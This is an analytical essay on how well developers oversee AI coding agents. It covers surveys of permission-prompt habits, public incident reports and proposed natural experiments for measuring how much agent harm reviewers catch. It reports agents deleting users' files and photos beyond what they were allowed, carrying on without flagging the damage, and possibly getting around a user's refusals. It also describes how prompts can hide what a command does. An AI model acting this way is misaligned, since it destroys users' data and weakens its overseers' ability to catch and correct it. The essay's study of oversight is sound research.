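An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading the output would get through about 9% of it. Checking code for faults is slower than reading prose, so the share anyone could properly check is smaller. But nobody needs to read everything. Much of an agent's output may be intermediate work that matters only if the final result is wrong, and a test can check some results faster than a person can read them.

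People at Anthropic have responded by spending more time organising their agents. Such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hochstein's examples include having one agent review another's output and building an agent to sort the other agents' requests. Sorting requests could save people more attention than reading them faster, if the sorting agent can tell which ones matter. The requests apparently don't make this clear, as one engineer complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same urgency.

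## Interviews with developers and reports of damage

Usage records can show that someone approved a command, but not whether they read it, understood it or were rushing to meet a deadline. Three studies published in 2026 asked people directly, mostly software developers. The answers help explain the records, although people do not always know, or admit, how carefully they check.

### Small tasks and shortcuts

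For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 had generous access to agents and rarely worried about the cost of running them, so their habits may not be typical of developers with less money or experience.

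The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but most of them rarely watched it work. On production software they usually gave agents small tasks. One participant said these took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that keeping tasks small made live monitoring unnecessary, but they did not test this.

If they are right, a low rate of interruptions in the usage records does not necessarily mean neglect. A developer who splits a job into twenty one-minute tasks can check the agent's work twenty times without ever interrupting it, while one who hands over the same job as a single two-hour task has to watch the agent or wait until the end. The interviews provide little evidence about such long tasks, since only a few participants let agents run for even 15 to 25 minutes.

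Participants talked most about reviewing finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. One wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code fitted together. When an agent fixed a fault, developers also felt they had to reread everything, in case it had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to save time:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.
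- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often submitted faulty code that had passed the supplied tests. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One participant said of unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." The effort model predicts this pattern of checking when faults are rare.

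Participants also checked more when mistakes mattered more. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

### Why people approve prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied permission prompts in *Let the Agent Do It?* They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

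| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They check more closely when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| They are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

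Participants gave different reasons for approving requests without much thought. One had seen so many similar requests that they "stopped caring", much as people become habituated to security warnings. Another was often in a rush to finish something. Others relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. A log would record the same click in each case, even though approving quickly may be sensible with a good sandbox and a serious risk in a rush. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

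Deadlines affected the review of finished work too. One participant said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code, tested that it worked and shipped it. This is direct testimony that time pressure reduces checking, but it comes from one person and does not show how many faults got through.

People can also approve a request without understanding what the agent will do. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected.

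A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. The same interviewee refused several of the agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. If an agent can reach the same harmful result another way, counting refusals overstates the catch rate.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

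Someone who reviews an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both kinds of oversight in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

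Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

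The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes developers who closely review everything except web searches. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. But a company should not assume that its careful code reviewers are also checking the agents' actions. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest could easily miss harm that left no trace in the code.

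Knowing about problems with agents did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about problems probably doesn't make people careless. People who give agents more work may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, but the survey did not count prompts.

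Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much independence they reported giving agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. A study that compares users with many prompts to users with few could therefore be comparing cautious people with relaxed ones.

Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it draining to handle approval requests and other interruptions, or to monitor agents while doing other work, were more likely to agree, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.24). This pattern is consistent with friction weakening oversight, but it could also arise because developers who struggle to understand the code find everything about supervising agents more draining.

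### Prompts that do not reveal what a command will do

Reading a prompt more carefully helps only if it contains the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

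Human review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports involved both. Clearer prompts would have helped the users who turned on auto-approval only if the clarity had led them to keep prompts on.

The paper's example of an uninformative prompt is "cargo build", a standard command for turning Rust source code into a working program. Building a program can also run scripts from outside packages it uses. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, its script could read the developer's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers.

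The prompt shows the same two words whether the packages are safe or not. A developer can approve it in a second, and would learn nothing more by studying it for an hour. To judge the command, the developer would have to inspect the packages. In the effort model, *k* is zero for someone who sees only this prompt, so making the prompt easier to read or giving the overseer more time would not raise the catch rate.

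Other prompts contain the necessary information but make it hard to find. When the researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a script of several commands to check that the file existed, make the change and display the result. It then offered to stop asking about the editing command, which would have let Codex edit other files with that command. In one of the 290 reports, a Codex prompt hid all but the first of several linked commands from the user.

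Even a short, fully visible command can be easy to misread. Willison (2025) quotes a command, "rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/", that Claude Code ran before a user lost most of the files on a Mac. It deletes three ordinary folders and then, because of the last two characters, the user's entire home directory. An attentive reader who knew the notation could have caught this, so fatigue and skill matter here, unlike with "cargo build".

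### From a reasonable request to lost files

In one of the 290 reports, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, destroyed a user's files while moving them. The user had 110 sensitive legal documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but the files on the computer were only empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Anyone who saw these commands would have seen a normal way to move files. The user could have discovered that the copies were empty by opening one before the agent deleted anything.

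The venture capitalist Nick Davidov had a similar experience with Claude Cowork. He had given it permission to remove temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent instead deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos. It used terminal commands, so the photos never went to the Trash. Davidov recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

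Auto-approval can let damage continue for longer. In another of the 290 reports, a user ran Codex in a fully automatic mode with written instructions to delete files only inside the project, but over two days it deleted personal photos from a different folder. A single broad approval can have the same effect. One user clicked "allow always" while Google's Gemini CLI was installing software, and the agent then deleted the user's documents, downloads and desktop files.

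In reports that showed when, if ever, users noticed the damage, they noticed immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. Of the reports that showed whether users could recover from the damage, 40% described permanent losses. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users often had to find the damage themselves.

To address the lack of information, the researchers built a file system that lists what each command changed and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage to files. With the list, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the changes as normal, but they still needed the user's approval.

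On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. A system can therefore interrupt users less while giving them better information. But a program answered the prompts in these tests, so they do not measure how many harmful changes a person would catch at the final review.

### The harm that nobody reports

People rarely file a report when oversight works, but one of the 290 reports describes such a case. A user asked GitHub's Copilot to move a file. Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt gave the user a chance to stop it.

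Suppose agents propose 100 destructive commands, and developers refuse 95 and approve five. The public record might contain only the five failures, even though developers caught 95% of the commands. If developers stayed as careful but used agents ten times as much, the number of reports would grow tenfold. We therefore cannot use the 290 reports to calculate a catch rate or to tell whether oversight is getting worse.

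The reports also can't show how much riskier auto-approval is than answering prompts. Auto-approval appears in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, but nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended safely.

Harm that people never discover is also missing. Security researchers reported the cases where the affected user remained unaware, and most of these involved an agent silently leaking passwords or keys. Ordinary users cannot report a theft they don't know about, so people probably notice less than 83% of all harm immediately.

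## How natural experiments could measure the effect on deployed agents

A natural experiment on deployed agents needs an event that made checking harder or easier for some overseers and not for others. Software updates, busy weeks and holidays provide many such events. The experiment also needs a count of the harmful actions that overseers missed, which is much harder to get because an approved harmful action looks the same in the records as an approved safe one. Researchers should therefore decide how to measure missed harm before they look for an event.

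### Planted test cases

Airports have the same difficulty, since real bombs almost never turn up in luggage. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally add a false image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of an ordinary bag. The machine records whether the screener flags the bag, then reveals that the threat was false. The airport can then calculate what share of the false threats each screener catches.

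Agent software could test overseers in the same way by showing a dangerous command in place of a harmless one, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. It would record the overseer's answer, discard the false command, and then show the real one for approval. To test people who review finished code, a company could plant a fault in a pull request and have its software block the merge.

Too many test cases would change the behavior they are supposed to measure, because people find more targets when targets are common. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the software adds ten fake harmful actions per 1,000, overseers see harmful actions eleven times as often as usual. Adding one per 1,000 only doubles the rate. Telling people immediately that they missed a test case is good training, but it could also make them more careful for a while, so a study of ordinary oversight should save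 the feedback for the end.

The test cases also have to resemble the harm that agents do in real use. Anthropic collected its 52 real oversteps from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Test cases collected this way would leave out harm that nobody noticed, so overseers might do better on the tests than in their normal work. Researchers should also plant some commands that look odd but are harmless, to measure the false alarm rate.

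### How many bad actions a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, as it appeared to among Anthropic's testers. A common standard is 80% power, which means that if the difference really is that large, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. With a 5% risk of a false positive and two groups of equal size, the number of bad actions needed in each group is

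*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.17, *p*₂ is 0.05 and *p* is their average, 0.11. The answer is about 105.

Without test cases, the researchers would have to find those 105 bad actions among ordinary ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, someone would have to check about 105,000 actions per group, which would take 875 hours at 30 seconds each.

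Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Distinguishing a 17% catch rate from a 14% one takes about 2,300 bad actions per group, or 2.3 million ordinary actions if nobody plants bad ones.

The formula is for independent answers, but a careless overseer will probably miss several test cases in a row. If each person sees five test cases and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, the study needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many test cases. Each group would then need about 190, for which 38 people would be enough.

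### Second reviews and later grading

A company that does not want to plant test cases can have a second person check a random sample of actions without seeing the first decision. The sample should come from everything the agent proposed, including actions that ran without a prompt. Sampling only the actions that triggered prompts would mislead when people's own rules determine which actions reach them, as in Yan's experiment. The same problem arises whenever a software change removes some prompts, because the remaining prompts cover a different mix of actions.

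Second reviewers miss things too, but their findings can still give a rough estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. If the second reviewer finds 40 bad actions and the first had refused eight of them, the estimate is 20%. This is too high if the second reviewer finds mainly the obvious cases. In Anthropic's experiment, using the automated check as the second reviewer would have given an estimate of 14.6% for the testers (137 out of 937), while their true catch rate was 13.6%. The error would be larger for harm that both reviewers find hard to see.

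Sampling risky-looking actions more heavily saves time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and a filter marks 2% of all actions as risky, including 80% of the bad ones. Then one in 25 marked actions is bad, and a reviewer would find 105 bad actions by checking about 2,600 marked ones. The company would still need to review some unmarked actions to learn about harm the filter misses.

Researchers could also grade the damage afterward, as Anthropic did with flagged sessions. This can reveal harm that no reviewer could have seen in a prompt. To compare two arrangements fairly, the graders need a random sample of all sessions, and they should not know which arrangement each session used.

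Graders also have to decide when the harm began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before a fault became visible was 67% of the run's length. Suppose an agent deletes a backup on 13 August, its permission settings change on 14 August and someone discovers the loss on 20 August. Dating the harm to its discovery would wrongly blame the new settings.

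However, identifying where a fault began is partly a matter of judgment. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate runs, and in 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labeled, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

### Looking, recognising and attempting

A change in missed harm does not show what happened to oversight, because the agent's behavior may have changed as well. Let *b* be the share of an agent's actions that are harmful, *s* the share of the harmful ones that someone looks at, and *q* the share that people catch when they look. Then

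missed harm per action = *b*(1 − *sq*)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and people look at 60% of the harmful actions and catch half of those. They miss 700 harmful actions per million actions. The company then installs an agent that does harm half as often, and people relax and look at only 30% of the harmful actions. They now miss 425 per million. Missed harm has fallen by 39%, even though the catch rate has halved from 30% to 15%.

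Planted test cases avoid this confusion because researchers choose the number of bad actions, so the results measure *sq* directly. Researchers can roughly estimate *s* from records of which prompts appeared and which pull requests someone opened. To estimate *b*, they need to grade everything the agent attempted, including the actions that people refused. If an agent is refused a deletion and retries it in different ways, all the tries count as one attempted harm, because counting each separately would inflate the catch rate.

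### The default change of August 2026

The most promising event so far is Anthropic making the automated check the default in Claude Code, because some customers got the new default weeks before others. Anthropic promised it to business customers "in the coming month" without giving a date, and they got it in late September, according to its changelog.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1–5 June | Customers on three outside cloud platforms could opt in to the check |
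| 7 August | Anthropic announced the new default |
| 14 August | The check became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 26 August | Prompts for shell commands gained a one-keystroke option to switch to the check |
| 19 September | A version of the check without extra charges became standard for Enterprise and API customers |
| 22 September | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the default model on the Pro and Team Standard plans changed from Sonnet to Opus |
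| 25 September | The check became the default for sessions through outside providers or with telemetry (usage reporting) turned off |
| 28 September | The check became the default on every plan and provider, and Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 |

For about six weeks, then, Enterprise and API accounts can serve as a comparison for Pro, Max and Team accounts. The difference-in-differences equation is

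*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *βD*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *Y*ᵢₜ is the missed harm per million actions for account *i* in week *t*. The term *α*ᵢ covers lasting differences between accounts, and *λ*ₜ covers anything that affects all accounts in a given week. *D*ᵢₜ is 1 once the new default applies to the account's plan and 0 before that, *ε*ᵢₜ is whatever remains, and *β* is the effect of the new default.

Suppose missed harm falls from 50 to 40 per million actions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and from 30 to 27 among business accounts. Then *β* = (40 − 50) − (27 − 30) = −7. The new default prevented seven harmful actions per million, provided that missed harm would have fallen by three per million in both groups without it.

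### Whether the comparison would be fair

That assumption is doubtful, because a hobbyist on the Pro plan and an engineer at a bank use agents differently. The equation removes constant differences between them, but not differences that are growing or shrinking. Researchers can estimate the gap for each week from May to early August and check whether it was steady. They could also limit the comparison to Team and Enterprise accounts, since organisations use both. Even if the gap was steady until early August, it might have widened later that month, when many offices are quiet and hobbyists may have more time to code.

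Advance notice is an easier problem to handle. Anthropic told users how to switch before 14 August, and Enterprise administrators could also turn the check on early. Researchers can exclude the week after the announcement and assign accounts to groups by their plan and settings on 6 August.

Users could also keep or return to manual approval. Dropping these users could bias the estimate, because they may be unusually careful or do unusually risky work. Keeping everyone in their original group avoids this problem, but *β* then measures the effect of changing the default, diluted by the people who ignored the change. It also captures little of the effect on the keenest users, who had probably already switched. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the check was first available as an option for Team users, with Enterprise and API users due to get it within days. Anthropic (2026)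 extended that option to the outside cloud platforms in June.

Users also started from different settings. The check replaced human review for those who had been answering prompts and added review for those who had turned prompts off. Users who had saved their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. An analysis should separate the results by how people worked in July, because a benefit to users who had no oversight could otherwise hide a loss among careful users.

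Other software changes limit how long the comparison can run. Opus 5.5 could have altered how often agents attempt harm, and the switch from Sonnet to Opus affected only some plans, so the study should end by 21 September. The shortcut introduced on 26 August encouraged the comparison group to adopt the check too, because it appeared on manual prompts, which business users were more likely to see. The period least affected by these changes is the 12 days from 14 to 25 August.

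Twelve days may be too short to observe serious harm. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains serious harm under the old default and one in 20,000 under the new one. Detecting that difference would take about 470,000 sessions per group. If only half the sessions switched, it would take about 2.2 million per group. Difference-in-differences would need even more, because it subtracts one uncertain change from another. Planted test cases would need far fewer sessions, but researchers cannot add them retroactively.

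The staggered dates can also bias the estimate. Suppose the check reduces missed harm by two per million actions in its first month and by six in its second, as users learn to work with it. In the second month, business accounts get the new default and their missed harm falls by two per million, while missed harm in the accounts that switched earlier falls by another four. If researchers used those earlier accounts as the comparison, they would wrongly conclude that the new default increased missed harm in business accounts by two per million. They should instead compare each group only with accounts that have not yet changed.

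After 28 September, few such accounts remain. According to the permission modes documentation, organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health information, still start in manual mode. They could serve as a later comparison, though their work may be unusual. The gap between 25 and 28 September is of little use because it was mostly a weekend.

These dates show only when Anthropic released each update. The new default takes effect once a user installs a recent enough version, and Windows users needed a later version than Mac and Linux users. Researchers would need to know which version each session ran and account for the possibility that people who update promptly differ from those who do not.

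### What the default change says about people

A good estimate of *β* would show whether the new default reduced harm, but not how the cost of checking affects human overseers, because the check took over most of their decisions. The new default also changed the agent's behavior, since Anthropic nudges Claude in this mode to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

If answering prompts used up some of developers' limited attention, those who stopped seeing prompts on 14 August should have caught more faults afterwards in the plans and finished code they still checked. Researchers could test this by planting faults in pull requests before and after a similar change and comparing the share that developers catch.

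Fewer prompts could also mean more code to review. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the check ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose to adopt it, so the check may not have caused the whole increase. Any increase it did cause could cancel out the benefit of fewer interruptions and leave the catch rate unchanged. Studying colleagues who review the code but do not use Claude Code would help separate the two effects, because they get the extra volume without the reduction in prompts.

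### Four other designs

Other events could show more directly how delay, workload or the absence of an overseer affects the catch rate.

| Source of variation | Comparison | Outcome | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-zone gaps or sudden queues delay reviews | Similar requests that got a quicker answer | Missed harm or planted faults | Busy periods change more than the delay |
| A rota sends requests to stricter or busier reviewers | Similar requests that went to other reviewers | Harm that surfaces later | Strict reviewers may not be better at recognising harm |
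| Repeated blocks by the automated check bring back manual prompts | Sessions that narrowly missed the threshold | Harm from later actions | The return of prompts also warns the user |
| Holidays remove reviewers, or outages remove the automated check | The same teams at other times, and teams elsewhere | Harm that began during the absence | The work changes as well as the oversight |

### Delays caused by a queue

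Comparing slow reviews with fast ones would be misleading, because reviewers may leave the hardest requests until last. Researchers need delays that are unrelated to the request.

If several teams share a pool of reviewers and one team's product launch suddenly adds 200 requests, the other teams' agents have to wait. For those teams, the queue can serve as an instrumental variable, meaning it changes the delay and affects harm only through that delay.

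In normal weeks, suppose the other teams wait one hour on average and six harmful changes per 1,000 get past review. During the launch they wait four hours and 7.5 get past. The estimated effect of delay is the change in harm divided by the change in waiting time:

(7.5 − 6) / (4 − 1) = 0.5 extra harmful changes per 1,000 for each hour of delay

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the queue lengthens the wait, which is easy to confirm. The second is that the queue is unrelated to the other teams' work, which researchers can partly check by comparing the size and type of those teams' requests before and during the launch. The third, that the queue affects harm only through delay, is the hardest to defend.

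In a busy week, reviewers may read faster to clear the backlog. If hurried reading caused 1.0 of the extra 1.5 harmful changes, delay caused only 0.5, and its true effect is about 0.17 per hour, a third of the estimate. Developers might also submit less careful work during a rush, which would raise the estimate, or managers might postpone their riskiest projects, which would lower it. Recording how long reviewers spend reading would help detect hurried reading. Otherwise, the study measures the effect of a busy period as a whole, which may still help a company decide how many reviewers to employ.

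Clock changes can alter how long requests wait for review without a surge in work. New York is usually five hours behind London, so two nine-to-five offices share three working hours. In 2026, American clocks went forward on 8 March and British clocks on 29 March. For those three weeks, the gap was four hours and the offices shared four working hours, so fewer requests had to wait overnight. Teams split between London and Paris could serve as a comparison, because those cities change their clocks together. The main weakness is that the American reviewers also lost an hour of sleep when their clocks changed.

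The effect of a delay depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that waits for permission does no further damage, although its overseer may forget the details of the task. But if the agent keeps working while its pull request waits for review, it can build on a fault.

Software can also refuse a command because nobody answered in time. Since 23 September, Claude Code has done this in sessions with the automated check, denying certain dangerous deletions if its question goes unanswered for two minutes. If a study counted these refusals as human catches, slow overseers would look better than fast ones.

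### Stricter and busier reviewers

If a company assigns agents' pull requests to reviewers by a rota that ignores the requests' content, each request gets a strict or lenient reviewer by chance. Researchers can measure each reviewer's strictness from their reviews of all other requests, then test whether the requests that went to strict reviewers caused less harm. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of agents' code, which would also create the conditions for such a study.

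Measuring how strict each reviewer is requires a long record of their reviews. The typical reviewer studied by Yu and colleagues had done 17 reviews and approved roughly 30%. That approval rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, large enough that many reviewers would seem strict or lenient by luck. With 200 reviews, the error falls to about three points. Those reviewers also worked on public projects where they could often choose what to review, so their assignments were not random.

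A reviewer who refuses more requests overall may still refuse fewer of the harmful ones. Suppose one reviewer refuses 20% of all requests but only 30% of the harmful ones, while another refuses 5% of all requests but 60% of the harmful ones. Requests sent to the first reviewer would lead to more harm, and researchers might wrongly conclude that refusing more requests is dangerous.

Workload is a better source of variation for studying the cost of checking. A rota might give a reviewer eight requests on some days and two on others. Comparing the same reviewer's catch rate on busy and quiet days keeps skill constant. The rota must not assign fewer requests when they are difficult, because busy days would then also have easier work.

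### When repeated blocks bring back prompts

Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Researchers could therefore use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases that barely crossed a cut-off with cases that barely missed it.

Among sessions that have just had two blocks in a row, researchers could compare those where the check narrowly blocks the next action with those where it narrowly allows it. Prompts return in the first group, while sessions in the second continue as before. The changelog mentions "severity-scored classification", so Anthropic may have a score that identifies these close calls. Researchers should count harm only from later actions, because the borderline action itself ran in one group and not the other. Comparing sessions that had 19 blocks with sessions that had 20 would not be enough, because a session with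 more blocks may have run longer or involved a more troublesome task.

Few ordinary sessions would reach the threshold of 20 blocks. In Anthropic's early tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with no harmful actions would need about 5,000 reviewed actions on average to reach 20 blocks. False alarms probably cluster in unusual tasks, but either way the results would apply to sessions with many blocks, not to ordinary ones.

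When prompts return, users also learn that something has gone wrong, so they may read the next few much more carefully than usual. The comparison would then overstate how well people check routine prompts. Sessions without a user present add no data to the comparison, because Claude Code ends them at the threshold.

### Holidays and outages

On Thanksgiving, a company's American reviewers are away, but agents run by colleagues in India may keep working. Researchers could compare harm that began that day with harm from the same teams on ordinary Thursdays, then subtract the corresponding difference for teams whose reviewers are in India. They would need to follow the work for several weeks because some faults take time to surface.

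Companies often postpone risky releases before a holiday, so agents might attempt less harm while reviewers are away. A simple count of harm could then make the absence of reviewers seem safe. Measuring harm as a share of the harmful actions that agents attempted would partly correct for this, though the actions attempted during the holiday might still be easier or harder to recognise than usual.

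An outage of the automated check would create the opposite situation, in which people suddenly have to review actions they had stopped seeing. According to the permission modes documentation, Anthropic can turn the check off remotely, and new sessions then start in manual mode. Researchers could compare sessions that the same users started shortly before and after the check was turned off, to test whether people who are used to working without prompts still notice dangerous commands. But users might respond by turning prompts off altogether or by stopping work until the check returned. The problem that led Anthropic to turn off the check might also have affected the agent.

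A brief failure is less useful. If the server returns no verdict on a single action, Claude Code denies it, so refusals rise without any person making a decision.

### Who has the data

Anthropic is in the best position to study the August change because it can link plans and permission settings to blocks, prompts and users' answers. But it has less information about sessions with telemetry turned off, many of which got the new default on 25 September, and it may never find out if an agent's change brings down a customer's website a month later.

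Employers can find out about that kind of harm. They have incident reports, reviewers' rotas and holiday calendars, and they can collect activity records from employees' Claude Code sessions. Since 11 September, employers have been able to label these records with the code repository, and since 3 November the records have also included the plan and provider. These details make it easier to connect an agent's session to a later failure, although someone still has to trace the failure to a particular action.

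Outside researchers mostly have public code repositories, which show who reviewed a code change, when, what they wrote and whether anyone later reversed it. Because the repositories don't show permission prompts, refused commands or the developer's plan, outsiders cannot form the groups needed to study the August change.

Researchers could compare pull requests by Claude Code with those by OpenAI's Codex before and after 14 August, but users whose settings did not change would dilute the effect. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automated review shortly before the announcement, so Codex may have been changing too. The dataset that Yu and colleagues used would not help, because it covers 2025 and Claude Code accounts for less than 2% of its repeat reviewers' reviews.

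Time zones and holidays are more promising for outside researchers. Git, the system that most public projects use to track changes, records the local time and time-zone offset of each change, so researchers can estimate when a developer normally works. They could then test whether changes that happened to wait overnight were more likely to need fixing later.

No published study appears to have used any of these designs to measure how many harmful agent actions people catch. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool in early 2026, but the study's title refers to adoption and impact, not oversight. Wu and colleagues still leave to future research the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as a session goes on.

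### When to run a randomised trial instead

Anthropic or a large employer could answer many of these questions more easily by assigning conditions at random. Claude Code already uses feature flags, which let Anthropic turn a feature on for some users before others. If a random half of accounts had received the new default a month early, researchers could have compared the two halves instead of comparing hobbyists with businesses.

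A trial could also separate friction from latency, which natural events tend to change together. Researchers could randomly assign people to see many or few harmless prompts, and separately randomize whether requests appear immediately or after an hour. Each planted test case would count in both comparisons. If the two effects were independent, about 210 test cases in total would be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 5% from either cause, assuming one test case per person. Testing whether delay is more harmful when there are many prompts would take a larger study.

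Randomising when each test case appears within a fixed-length session would help answer the question about fatigue that Anthropic's experiment left open.

Trials are less suitable for studying serious harm, which may be too rare to appear in a few weeks and too damaging to risk on purpose. A hospital should not remove the reviewers from half of its live systems to see what its agents do. But if a public holiday or several resignations have already left some of those systems without reviewers, researchers can study what happened without having caused it.
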